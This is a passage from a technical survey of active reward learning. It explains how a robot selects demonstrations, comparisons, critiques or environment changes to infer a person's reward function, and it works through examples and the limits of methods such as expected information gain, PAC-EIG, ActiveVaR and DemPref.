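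Lopes and colleagues tried the method on a line of 21 points from −1 to 1, where the reward peaked at 0.15 and the best action was always to move towards the peak. They first gave the robot the best actions at three points at each end. The robot then asked for the best action at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, after which its policy was optimal. This sequence is close to the bisection method for finding a maximum.

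On a 15-by-15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, the method reached the same error as random questioning with about a third as many samples. On a 10-by-10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward, it had no apparent advantage. Lopes and colleagues explain that if rewards in different squares are independent, an answer in one square gives little information about the right action in another, so the robot has to ask nearly everywhere.

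That explanation may be too pessimistic. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) chose questions that did better than random ones on a 7-by-7 grid with independent rewards. The best action in a square depends on rewards several steps away, so the best actions in different squares are related even when the prior treats their rewards as independent. Lopes and colleagues had also approximated the posterior only near one best-fitting reward, which could have hidden some of the disagreement.

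Candidate reward functions can give an action different probabilities even when the same action is best under all of them. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states and β = 2. In the first state, each of two actions is worth 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9, independently, so either could be better. In the second state, one action is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and the other is worth 1. The policy-entropy score is 0.860 in the first state and 1.0 in the second, so the robot asks for a demonstration in the second state, where the best action is already certain.

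These scores treat two probabilities as different however close they are. In the second state, the person picks the better action with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994. With the ten bins that Bajgar and colleagues used in their experiments, both would fall in the top bin, so the score would be zero and the robot would correctly ask in the first state. For a less careful person, with β = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95, which fall in different bins, so the example does work with ten bins.

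Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by looking only at which action is best. They start from a finite list of candidate rewards. For a candidate i, let hᵢ(s, a) be 1 if a is a best action in state s and −1 if it is not. The candidates then vote, weighted by their posterior probabilities pᵢ:

W(s) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ hᵢ(s, a)

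The robot asks for a demonstration wherever W is smallest. At A, the candidates that favour the detour have a total probability of 0.977, so W = 0.977 − 0.023 = 0.95. At B, the candidates that favour crossing have a total probability of 0.510 and the rest have 0.490, so W = 0.02. A demonstration at B is therefore evidence against candidates that hold about half of the total probability, as in a binary search.

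The update also differs from the Boltzmann model in that it multiplies a candidate's probability by one fixed number if the person's action is best under that candidate, and by a smaller fixed number if it is not, no matter how much worse it is than the best action. Melo and Lopes proved that with this rule and N candidates, the probability of picking the wrong candidate after t questions is at most N(1 − λ)^t. This probability is therefore at most δ after (1/λ) ln(N/δ) questions.

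The constant λ is at most ¼, and it is larger when the person rarely errs and when there is always a question that splits the candidates well. Suppose there are two actions, the person errs 5% of the time, the robot assumes an error rate of 10%, and the questions split the candidates well. Then λ is 0.11, and 90 questions are enough to choose among 1,000 candidates with 95% confidence, while 152 are enough for a million.

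The proof assumes that the true reward is on the list of candidate rewards, that the robot overestimates the person's error rate, and that each candidate has one best action in every state. It also assumes that the robot can move between any two groups of similar states in steps that each change only one candidate's recommendation. This last condition holds when the states lie on a line and each candidate peaks at a different place, but it fails when the list covers every possible policy.

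The 95% confidence also applies to the policy rather than to the specific reward. Before the first question, the method groups rewards that have the same best actions, keeps one from each group, and gives it the whole group's probability. In the two-room example, it would merge the original reward with the shaped one. A final probability of 0.95 would mean that the robot had probably found the right policy, but the choice of reward within the group would be arbitrary.

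### How much is at stake

A robot that looks only for disagreement will ask about choices that hardly matter. ActiveVaR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in their work on risk-aware learning, scores each state by how much the current policy might lose from there:

score(s) = VaR_α(V\*(s) − V^π(s))

Here π is the best policy for the most probable reward, and VaR is the regret bound used earlier, calculated separately for each starting state. After one demonstrated detour, π takes the detour at both forks. Its 95% VaR is 0 at A and 3 at B, so the robot asks for a demonstration at B.

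Brown and colleagues compared ActiveVaR with policy entropy on a grid with coloured squares. Both methods chose a state in the same corner for the first demonstration. For the second, policy entropy chose another state beside a blue square. ActiveVaR chose one beside a yellow square, because every path from the right-hand side crossed blue, so learning more about blue could not improve the policy.

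The advantage over random questions depended on the task. On grids full of informative squares, random questions did well too. In a layout with a barrier and only a few informative states, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01. The approach also suits tasks without a grid. In a simulated table-setting task, the robot generated 50 arrangements of the objects, found the one where its planned position for a vase might be furthest from the correct position, and asked for a demonstration with that arrangement. It made smaller placement errors this way than with random arrangements.

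ActiveVaR can select the wrong state for a demonstration because the regret measured from one state may come from a choice made in a later one. In a counterexample from Bajgar and colleagues, both actions in a first state lead to a second state. One action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, but the robot does not know which. In the second state, one action gives 10 and the other −10, again in unknown order, and the task ends. A robot that chooses at random has a regret of 10 from the second state and 2 + 10γ from the first, so if γ is above 0.8, ActiveVaR selects the first state.

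If the task is equally likely to start in either state, the expected regret before any question is

½(2 + 10γ) + ½ × 10 = 6 + 5γ

which the paper misprints as 6 + 10γ. With γ = 0.9 this is 10.5. An answer in the first state lowers it only to 9.5, while an answer in the second lowers it to 1. But this only counts against ActiveVaR when the person gives one action at a time. If the person demonstrates a whole trajectory from the first state, the robot sees both choices, and the first state is the better place to ask.

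A more direct approach is to calculate how much an answer would improve the policy. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, call this the expected myopic gain. For each possible answer, the robot updates its posterior, finds the new best policy and compares it with the old one, judging both by the updated posterior. It then averages the improvement over the answers, using their predicted probabilities:

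gain(s) = Σₐ P(a | s) × (V of new policy − V of old policy)

Suppose a robot will have to choose only at B. Its best policy is currently the detour, because the mean cost of the mud is 14.2. There is a 0.49 probability that the person crosses at B, in which case the mean falls to 8.6 and the robot switches, saving 3.4. Asking for a demonstration at B therefore gains about 1.65 on average, nearly all of the robot's current expected loss of 1.7. Asking at A gains 0.25. For a robot that will choose only at A, asking at A gains 0.05 and asking at B gains exactly zero, because neither answer at B would change its route at A.

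No other rule can beat this one on average if the robot may ask only one question, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a series of questions. Cohn and colleagues tested the rule on a 21-by-21 grid with 2,500 possible rewards. It was best on the first question at every discount factor γ they tried. With γ = 0.2, choosing questions by policy entropy was no better than choosing them at random, because the questions were about places the robot would reach too late to matter. But with γ = 0.99, policy entropy led to a lower loss than this rule after the fourth and fifth questions.

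Computing the gain also takes a lot of computation, because every possible answer to every possible question needs a separate posterior and plan. If the answers are whole trajectories, there are far too many to do this for each one. Bajgar and colleagues therefore measure how much an answer would teach the robot, without working out what the robot would then do.

### What an answer would teach

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the average drop in the posterior's entropy once the answer arrives. Bajgar and colleagues call it Reward-EIG when the entropy is that of the reward. It has an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

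EIG(s) = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would be, on average, if the robot knew the reward. Some unpredictability would remain because a Boltzmann-rational person chooses partly at random. The difference between the terms is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the reward.

At B, the posterior gives the detour a probability of 0.513, so the first term is 0.9995 bits. The choice of a person with c = 9 has an entropy of 0.275 bits there, and the choice of a person with c = 1 or 20 is almost completely predictable, so the second term is 0.136 bits. The EIG is 0.86 bits. At A, the terms are 0.171 and 0.035 bits, and the EIG is 0.14 bits.

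A third fork has two identical paths, so a person takes each with probability ½ whatever the penalty for mud. The choice has the maximum entropy, 1.000, but it would be just as unpredictable to someone who knew the reward, so the EIG is 1 − 1 = 0.

Someone who left out the second term would ask at this third fork for ever, because 1.000 is more than 0.9995. A method that Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023 leaves it out. It was the first to ask for whole trajectories, and it scores a starting state by the total entropy of the predicted actions along the way:

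score(s₀) = E[ Σₜ H(predicted action in sₜ) ]

Bajgar and colleagues showed how choosing demonstrations by action entropy can fail. They used a 6-by-6 grid with a goal worth 100, three kinds of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail" in one corner that nobody can leave. All five actions in the jail have the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational person chooses each with equal probability. The entropy is therefore log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the largest possible value, at every step of the trajectory. A demonstration from the jail provided no useful information and left the scores unchanged, so the method selected the jail again in every round. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG, a variant that concentrates on regret, both learned an optimal policy within 10 rounds in all 16 runs.

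Policy entropy would have avoided this problem. Under every candidate reward, each action in the jail has a probability of 0.2, so all the candidates fall in the same bin and the policy entropy is zero. Policy entropy measures only the disagreement between candidates, whereas action entropy also includes the randomness in the person's choices.

For trajectories, the robot has to estimate the EIG by simulation. It samples rewards from the posterior, simulates trajectories under each one, and averages

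log p(τ | r) − log p(τ)

where τ is a simulated trajectory, r is the reward that produced it, and p(τ) is its average probability over all the sampled rewards. Bajgar and colleagues, in the earlier of their two papers on the subject, spent more of the simulations on the promising starting states. This gave the same results with about half as many simulations.

The EIG estimate depends entirely on the sampled rewards. If an MCMC walk has missed a group of plausible rewards, the remaining samples may all predict the same behaviour, and the estimated EIG will be close to zero even for a question that would expose the mistake. AVRIL's stall after about 10 requests, described earlier, shows that a sound acquisition function cannot make up for a poor posterior.

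A trajectory usually gives more information than one action but less than the same number of actions at separately chosen states. If the person walks past A and then B, the EIG of the pair is 0.97 bits, slightly less than the sum of their separate values, because the two answers reveal partly the same thing. In the earlier paper's experiments, trajectories averaged 8.8 steps. One trajectory was clearly more useful than one action, but 8.8 single actions, each at a chosen state, were more useful than one trajectory. The choice therefore depends on how much effort each takes the person. A driver may find it easier to drive for a minute than to label nine unrelated snapshots.

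### Learning only what the robot needs

Reward-EIG treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally worth removing, so a robot that only needs a good policy could waste questions on learning exactly how bad the places it already avoids are. Bajgar and colleagues found a flaw in the obvious remedy, which is to maximise the information gained about the policy's regret. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two others. One of those two is worth 50 and the other −100, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Picking one of them at random would be worth −25 on average, so it takes the safe action. Its regret is then 50 either way. Because the regret is already known, the score is zero, even though the robot is certainly making a mistake that one answer would correct.

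PAC-EIG avoids this by keeping track of each alternative action separately. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this is essentially the condition that the 95% VaR is below ε. The regret of the robot's action π(s) relative to an alternative a is

R(s, a) = max{0, Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π(s))}

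The method sorts each of these into one of three classes, with E standing for the whole collection:

- "correct" if R(s, a) = 0
- "approximately correct" if R(s, a) is above 0 but below ε(1 − γ)
- "not correct" if R(s, a) is ε(1 − γ) or more

The threshold contains the factor 1 − γ because a loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to ε in discounted terms. The score of a starting state is the information that a trajectory τ from there would give about E:

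PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D)

In the example with the safe action, the robot does not know which of the two alternatives is better than its own action, so E is uncertain and the score is positive.

The two scores agree if the robot must choose at both forks, A and B, because its mistakes would then reveal c completely. They disagree if the robot will choose only at A but can ask for a demonstration at either fork. An answer at A gives 0.13 bits about whether the detour at A is right, and an answer at B gives 0.02 bits. The robot therefore asks at A if it uses PAC-EIG, but still asks at B if it uses Reward-EIG. Asking at A is barely needed, though, because the detour there is already right with probability 0.977.

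While learning, the robot takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, even if another action has lower expected regret. At B it would cross the mud, which is optimal with probability 0.510 but has an expected regret of 3.9, compared with 1.7 for the detour. The proof of the method's guarantee depends on this rule, but the robot can use a different rule for its final policy.

The proof has four steps. If a policy's regret is at least ε, there must be some state where its action loses at least ε(1 − γ). If the robot has not yet met the PAC condition, at least one state therefore has a probability of δ/|S| or more of such a loss, where |S| is the number of states. The robot's action in that state also has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being optimal, where |A| is the number of actions. A Boltzmann-rational person behaves differently in the two cases, so observing them there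 must give at least a certain amount of information. The total uncertainty about E is finite, and dividing it by this minimum gives a limit on the expected number of questions:

4h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

Here h is the initial uncertainty about E, which is at most ln 3 × |S| |A| (|A| − 1).

For 64 states, 4 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, h is at most 844 and the guaranteed gain per question is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the same units. So the limit is about 2.4 × 10¹² questions, which would take a person about 75,000 years to answer at one per second.

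In practice, tens of questions are enough. For the 10-by-10 grid in the experiments below, the formula gives a limit of about 9 × 10¹² questions, but a weighted version of PAC-EIG met the condition after about 50. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the limit is tight. It is so loose because each step of the proof is based on the worst case, such as the danger being spread thinly over every state or each answer revealing only the minimum.

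The theorem is still useful because it guarantees that some question scores above a fixed minimum whenever the PAC condition is unmet, which rules out the failure in the jail. It also covers demonstrators whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula, which the guarantee of Melo and Lopes does not. But the probability in the PAC condition comes from the robot's posterior, so if the assumed β is wrong, the robot can meet the condition with a policy whose true regret is far above ε.

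### Results on random grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on two kinds of random grid, with 16 runs of each and 150 rounds of questions per run. Every square had its own reward, drawn from a normal distribution.

On the 10-by-10 grids, the task could start from only two squares, which made much of the grid irrelevant to the robot. The weighted version of PAC-EIG, which multiplies each possible loss by how often the policy is expected to visit the state, performed best. By round 50, its policy had zero true regret and was PAC with ε = δ = 0.1. ActiveVaR reduced uncertainty about the reward about as well as Reward-EIG, but both had higher regret than the weighted method. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as those two, so the advantage came from the weighting rather than from measuring information about regret.

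On the 8-by-8 grids, the task could start anywhere and the demonstrator made more mistakes. Both information-based methods had lower regret and lower uncertainty about the reward than the older methods, except ActiveVaR, which roughly matched them. Targeting the reward rather than regret made little difference, presumably because almost every square mattered to the policy. Action entropy improved at first but stalled after about 50 rounds, when it began returning to squares with several equally good actions.

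ActiveVaR's results are better than its counterexample would suggest, and it is simple to compute. In Lunar Lander, Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL did better when either ActiveVaR or Reward-EIG chose starting points from 100 candidates than when starting points were random. All of these experiments compare the scores under ideal conditions, because the simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann formula with the β that the methods assumed.

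### Choosing the environment

Sometimes the robot can choose the environment as well as the starting state. Changing an object's weight or friction costs a laboratory much less than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner pick an environment from a fixed list before each demonstration. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

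The method first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then picks the environment with the largest information gain, which here means the one that would reveal most about the combinations of weights that earlier demonstrations have left most uncertain. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the regret in a new environment is at most roughly

(a term that shrinks like 1/nm) + (a term that does not shrink)

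The first term covers whatever the listed environments can reveal, and apart from the initial pass, it does not grow with the length of the list. The second covers features of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any listed one. Neither more demonstrations nor a better choice among the listed environments can reduce it. In the two-room example, if every listed building had working doors, this error would remain for a building where a door jams.

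In tests on random environments with 20 states, Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations from a list of 10 environments, then measured the worst regret over 1,000 new environments. When the list was varied, the worst regret was 0.136 for the full method, 0.196 for going through the list in turn, and 0.244 for staying in one environment. A version that skipped the initial pass, and so had no guarantee, did slightly better than the full method, at 0.126. When all the environments differed from each other by similar amounts, the full method was only slightly better than taking turns, at 0.029 compared with 0.032.

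In another test, the learner chose among 100 mazes and often picked unsolvable ones, where every goal was walled off and the demonstrator wandered at random. The wandering was informative because it showed that no ordinary square was better than any other. A demonstrator in the jail also acts at random, but every candidate reward predicts this, so the learner learns nothing. The demonstrator's actions have high entropy in both cases, so the learner cannot use entropy alone to tell which demonstrations would be informative.

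### When the score reaches zero

A robot could stop asking when its best score gets close to zero. What it may then conclude depends on the acquisition function.

| Acquisition function | What a score of zero means | What can still be wrong or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | All plausible rewards put the person's action probabilities in the same bins | Any difference between rewards that predict similar behaviour |
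| Generalised binary search | With two actions, the candidates are evenly split, so this is the best question to ask. A score of 1 means that they agree | At a score of 1, everything about the reward except the best action |
| ActiveVaR | The current policy has no regret from this state with probability at least α | The loss in the remaining cases, whatever its size |
| Expected myopic gain | No single answer would improve the policy | Decisions that several answers together would change |
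| Action entropy | The robot can predict the person's actions with certainty | Any difference between rewards that predict the same actions |
| Reward-EIG | The answer has the same probabilities under every plausible reward | Every difference between those rewards |
| PAC-EIG | The answer would give no information about which of the robot's actions are wrong | Whether they are wrong, if only a forbidden question could show it |

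If Reward-EIG is zero for every question the robot may ask, the robot can't learn anything about the reward by asking, but its posterior can still be wide. For example, suppose the robot is evenly split between the cost pairs (9, 4) and (12, 7), which no choice at A can distinguish. The EIG of asking at A is then zero, and one bit of uncertainty remains.

A score can also be very small without being zero. Suppose the robot may ask only at A, has ruled out c = 1, and considers c = 9 and c = 20 equally likely. A person with either value would nearly always take the detour, so the EIG is about 0.003 bits, while the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the person could also demonstrate at B, the best available score would rise to 0.86 bits with no change in the posterior. The guarantee for PAC-EIG does not apply here, because it assumes the robot may ask in any state.

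A robot that stopped asking for demonstrations when its best score fell below 0.01 bits would therefore stop immediately. If it then had to choose a route at B, it would have a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one.

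## Asking for comparisons and other kinds of answer

Suppose a robot has narrowed the cost of the mud, c, to 9 or 20. It would learn almost nothing from another demonstration at fork A, because the person will take the detour either way. The robot could instead show the person two recordings, one of a robot crossing the mud once and one of a robot taking the detour three times, and ask which is better. The person would rarely demonstrate either at A. But the three detours cost 12 in total, so someone with c = 9 should prefer the crossing and someone with c = 20 should prefer the detours. The expected information gain (EIG) of this question is about 0.86 bits, the same as for a demonstration at fork B.

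There are also practical reasons to switch from demonstrations to comparisons. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that people find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints, and that they seem to want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. People can compare two options without any skill at the controls. But each choice provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration contains many choices.

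The usual model of the answer is the Boltzmann formula with the total reward of a whole trajectory, R(ξ), in place of the Q-value:

P(person picks ξ₁) = exp(R(ξ₁)) / (exp(R(ξ₁)) + exp(R(ξ₂)))

Most of this work assumes that R(ξ) is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, such as its length or its distance from an obstacle, so only the weights, w, are unknown.

Comparisons can also separate some rewards that demonstrations cannot. In the two-room example, the original and shaped rewards predict the same behaviour. Suppose the robot shows the person two one-step clips that start in the lounge, one of staying and one of leaving. The clips are worth 1 and 0 under the original reward, and 0 and −10 under the shaped one, so the person picks staying with probability 0.73 under the original reward and 0.99995 under the shaped one. This works only if the person judges the clips alone.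 Someone who also considers what will happen after the clips end is comparing Q-values, which differ by 1.9 under both rewards, so their answer gives no evidence about which reward is right.

### Why identical options get the top score

The robot needs a score to decide which trajectories to show. Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia proposed one in 2017 that is now known as volume removal. An answer q multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by P(q | w), so the probabilities add up to less than 1 until Bayes' rule rescales them. The score is the expected size of this drop. If p(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over the posterior, and the question has K options, then

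1. score = Σ p(q)(1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)²
2. Σ p(q)² ≥ 1/K, because the K probabilities add up to 1, so the score is at most 1 − 1/K
3. if all K options are the same trajectory, each p(q) is 1/K, and the score is exactly 1 − 1/K

So no question can score higher than one whose options are identical, even though the answer provides no information. At the fork, after one observed detour, the question about the mud and the three detours scores 0.4997, while showing the same clip twice scores 0.5.

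In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues discovered this flaw. Their printed proof mistakenly averages the squared probabilities instead of squaring the averages, which would give a perfectly informative question a score of zero, but the conclusion holds either way. They also explain why volume removal had worked in earlier experiments. Finding the pair of trajectories with the best score is hard, so the search usually gets stuck on a pair with a worse score, which is therefore more useful.

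Even when the options differ, they can be too similar for a person to judge. Suppose a robot's estimate of the right speed for reaching towards a plate ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split this range in half, the robot could ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A real person would have to guess, even though a perfect judge could answer.

### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

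Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with expected information gain (EIG), which is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own uncertainty. For two identical clips, both terms are 1 bit, so the EIG is zero, the lowest possible value. For the mud and the three detours, the terms are 0.9995 and 0.136 bits, so the EIG is about 0.86 bits. A question therefore scores high only if the robot cannot predict the answer and the person can answer easily. EIG takes about as much computation as volume removal.

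The same correction separates Reward-EIG from action entropy when a robot chooses where to ask for a demonstration. It matters more with comparisons because the robot can construct any pair of trajectories, including pairs that nobody could tell apart.

The 2019 paper also lets people answer "about equal". The model has a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person notices:

P(person picks ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁)))

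The remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, a person gives this answer 46% of the time when the trajectories have equal rewards, and 10% of the time when the rewards differ by 3. Identical trajectories no longer get the highest possible volume-removal score, because the three answers aren't equally likely.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both scores in simulations of four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a robot arm. They drew 100 random sets of weights for each task and let the robot choose from 500,000 possible questions. The estimated weights aligned with the true ones faster under EIG on every task, with or without the extra answer. Without the extra answer, the simulated people picked the worse trajectory between 5.1 and 6.0 times per run under volume removal, and between 2.8 and 3.5 times under EIG. The difference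 was largest in the early questions. The simulated people made mistakes according to the same formula that the second term of EIG relies on, so the simulations did not test what happens when that formula is wrong.

The user studies are better evidence on that point. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve about a real Fetch robot. Each person got 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the EIG questions as easier on all three tasks. On the driving and tossing tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and preferred the behaviour learned from the EIG questions.

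### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues (2021) combined demonstrations and comparisons in DemPref. The robot first collects one or more demonstrations and uses them to form a belief about the weights. It then asks for comparisons, choosing each by its EIG under the current belief. The method has no test for when to switch to comparisons, since the robot uses all the demonstrations first.

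The argument for putting the demonstration first is that it provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot can choose better questions after seeing it. This proves the case only for a single question. Extending the proof to a series would require showing that picking the best question at each step gives the best series. The 2021 paper acknowledges that EIG has no such guarantee, though the 2019 paper had claimed one. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

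The robot stops when even the best remaining question is worth less than it costs:

max over Q of [EIG(Q) − cost(Q)] < 0

Suppose the robot at the fork can only ask about the mud and the three detours, and the designer has it stop asking when the EIG of a question falls below 0.1 bits. The first question has an EIG of 0.86 bits. If the person prefers the detours, asking again has an EIG of 0.24 bits. If the person gives the same answer, a third question would have an EIG of only 0.02 bits, so the robot stops.

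Bıyık and colleagues call this rule optimal, but the proof in the 2019 paper only compares stopping with asking a list of questions fixed in advance. A question whose EIG is slightly below the threshold can still be worth asking if its answer helps in choosing the next question. Like any threshold on EIG, the rule also does not account for regret.

With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the robot learned the weights as well as it did with 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in the arm task. Three demonstrations worked better than one in the first two tasks but worse in the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Bıyık and colleagues explain that poor demonstrations can concentrate the belief around the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

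The formula for the initial belief may contribute to this problem. It multiplies the prior by exp(β R(ξ)) for each demonstration ξ and leaves out the Boltzmann denominator, so it gives more weight to reward functions under which the demonstration has a high total reward, even if every alternative has a higher one.

In a study with a real robot arm, 15 people compared DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons, with Bayesian IRL, which used five demonstrations. They thought the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred the method. Bayesian IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, so when the obstacle was closer in the test, the robot did not reach for the goal. People did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about the roughly 45-second wait for each question. This version still used volume removal, and one participant had trouble understanding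 the questions.

### Critiques

Whole trajectories are awkward to compare when each is good in some places and bad in others. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) proposed that the robot show one trajectory and let the person cut it into segments and label each one good or bad. Every action gets the label of its segment. The probability that an action is labelled good is the Boltzmann probability of choosing it, and the probability that it is labelled bad is one minus that.

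To choose which trajectory to show, the robot samples rewards from the posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and estimates how much the labels would change its belief. Because the robot plans each trajectory for a single reward, the movement is coherent enough for a person to judge.

On 8-by-8 grids, a trajectory of eight actions needed about two cuts on average. Cui and Niekum compared these critiques with asking for the best action in each of eight separate states, which they selected using the method of Lopes and colleagues. On the most complex grids, the critiques reduced the policy's loss more slowly per round but faster per unit of effort. The advantage per unit of effort depends on counting a cut as the same effort as one demonstrated action. A simulated expert did all the labelling.

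The formula for the labels also has a flaw when several actions are equally good. At a fork with two identical paths, a person would label either one good, but the formula gives that label a probability of only 0.5. Cui and Niekum set β to 200 in their main tests. At that setting, a reward that makes the proposed path better by just 0.05 gives the label a probability of almost 1. Each such label therefore doubles the odds that the person prefers the proposed path, even though they have no preference.

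### Choosing between reward functions

Engineers often write a reward function, watch what the robot does, and adjust the function until the behaviour looks right. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this process into a series of questions. The robot offers a few candidate reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. The method again models the answer with a Boltzmann formula, in which the probability of picking a candidate depends on how good the behaviour it produces is under the designer's true reward.

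In one example, Alice is training an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward weights until the assistant picks the best flight on the list, a non-stop one for $7. Because the assistant never picked an overnight flight by mistake, she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one. Asking Alice for the best reward function would not have revealed the problem. The assistant instead asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One picks a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but her choice of the daytime one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

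In another version, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the robot fixes the rest. Mindermann and colleagues tested both versions with simulated designers, on a flight-shopping task and a grid with hot and cold objects. After 20 questions, regret in new environments was much lower than when the designer had chosen from the full range of reward functions.

In one experiment by Mindermann and colleagues, the learner became falsely certain because it assumed the reward was a simple weighted sum of features, when the true reward also included interactions between them. The entropy of its belief became low, but its regret in the test environments stayed high. The designer's answers had ruled out nearly all the candidate rewards, which had never included the true one. When the researchers allowed for interactions, the learner did well, even though it still offered the designer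 only simple weighted sums. The method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment.

### Changing the environment

A robot that wants to know about a missing feature can ask for a demonstration somewhere else. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner alter the environment before each demonstration, for example by moving a wall. The learner picks the environment in which even its best policy has the highest expected regret:

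max over environments T of [min over policies π of E[regret of π in T]]

Suppose the learner at the fork can set the detour to any length. After one observed detour, expected regret is highest, at 2.8, when the detour costs 14.2. The posterior mean cost of the mud is also 14.2, so the learner picks the detour length that makes it indifferent between the two routes.

In one maze example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. In a fixed maze, the learner would see only one goal. By redesigning the maze, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds. The mazes it picks can generally be solved, because all policies do about equally badly in an unsolvable maze, so the regret is close to zero.

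The score also provides a stopping rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if it reaches zero, the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward is optimal in every environment the learner could have chosen. This guarantee does not cover other environments and, like the earlier bounds on regret, depends on the learner's posterior.

Comparisons can use the same idea without anyone rebuilding a room. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the robot generate a hypothetical scene, such as a road with gravel in place of grass. The robot samples several rewards from its belief, plans the best trajectory for each in that scene, and finds the pair of trajectories with the highest EIG. An outer search looks for the scene whose best pair has the highest EIG. In simulations and a user study, *CRED* learned rewards more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods.

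### When the demonstrations have taught the wrong thing

All of these methods assume that the robot's starting belief is sound. If poor demonstrations have made the robot confident about something false, questions chosen by EIG will avoid the error, because asking about it seems to offer no new information. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes a method for this problem.

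People can't attend to everything at once. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. The robot may then learn a reward function that ignores the distance to the person.

The method first sorts the features into three groups. An earlier technique by the same group uses the variance in the demonstrations to detect which features the person taught poorly. A language model, GPT-5.2, judges which features are irrelevant to the task, and the robot asks it ten times about each one. The robot then summarises its belief about the weights as a normal distribution and edits it:

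- For well-taught features, it keeps the mean and the spread.
- For poorly taught features, it discards what the demonstrations suggested and makes the belief flat.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the belief around zero, more tightly the more often the language model called the feature irrelevant.

The robot then chooses comparisons by EIG as usual, but the edit changes which ones it chooses. Suppose that, after the demonstrations, the robot's belief about one weight is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Comparing two trajectories that differ only in that feature, by 5 units, has an EIG of about 0.01 bits, so the robot will ask about something else. If the belief is instead spread evenly from −1 to 1, the same comparison has an EIG of 0.54 bits.

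The second part of the method is an explanation before each comparison, in which the robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. The person's choice is then modeled as depending only on the features named in the explanation.

Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a utensil near a stove and one with a coffee mug near a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that did not. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the features that mattered, which made 20 cases across the two scenes. The score was the true reward of the 20 trajectories the robot ranked highest in a test set, scaled by the range of rewards in that set.

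Across all 20 cases, the edited belief beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one case, where the demonstrations did not account for the distance to a person or whether the utensil pointed at them. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the gain comes from discarding what was learned from the poor demonstrations.

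The explanations had mixed results in simulation. When one feature was poorly taught, they helped for the first few questions, but the score then fell. A person who considers only the distance to the human reveals nothing about how to trade that distance off against the distance to the laptop. The weights have a limited total size, so as the weight on the first feature grew, the others shrank. With explanations added, the standard method levelled off at a lower score than it did without them.

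### The user study and the diagnosis

Each of the 12 participants in the user study tried all four combinations of edited or unedited belief, with or without explanations. The robot started with data from a simulated demonstrator who had ignored the distance to either the laptop or the human, and the participants gave no demonstrations themselves. The researchers told the participants the four aims of the task, showed them three good trajectories, and asked them ten comparisons for each of the two neglected features.

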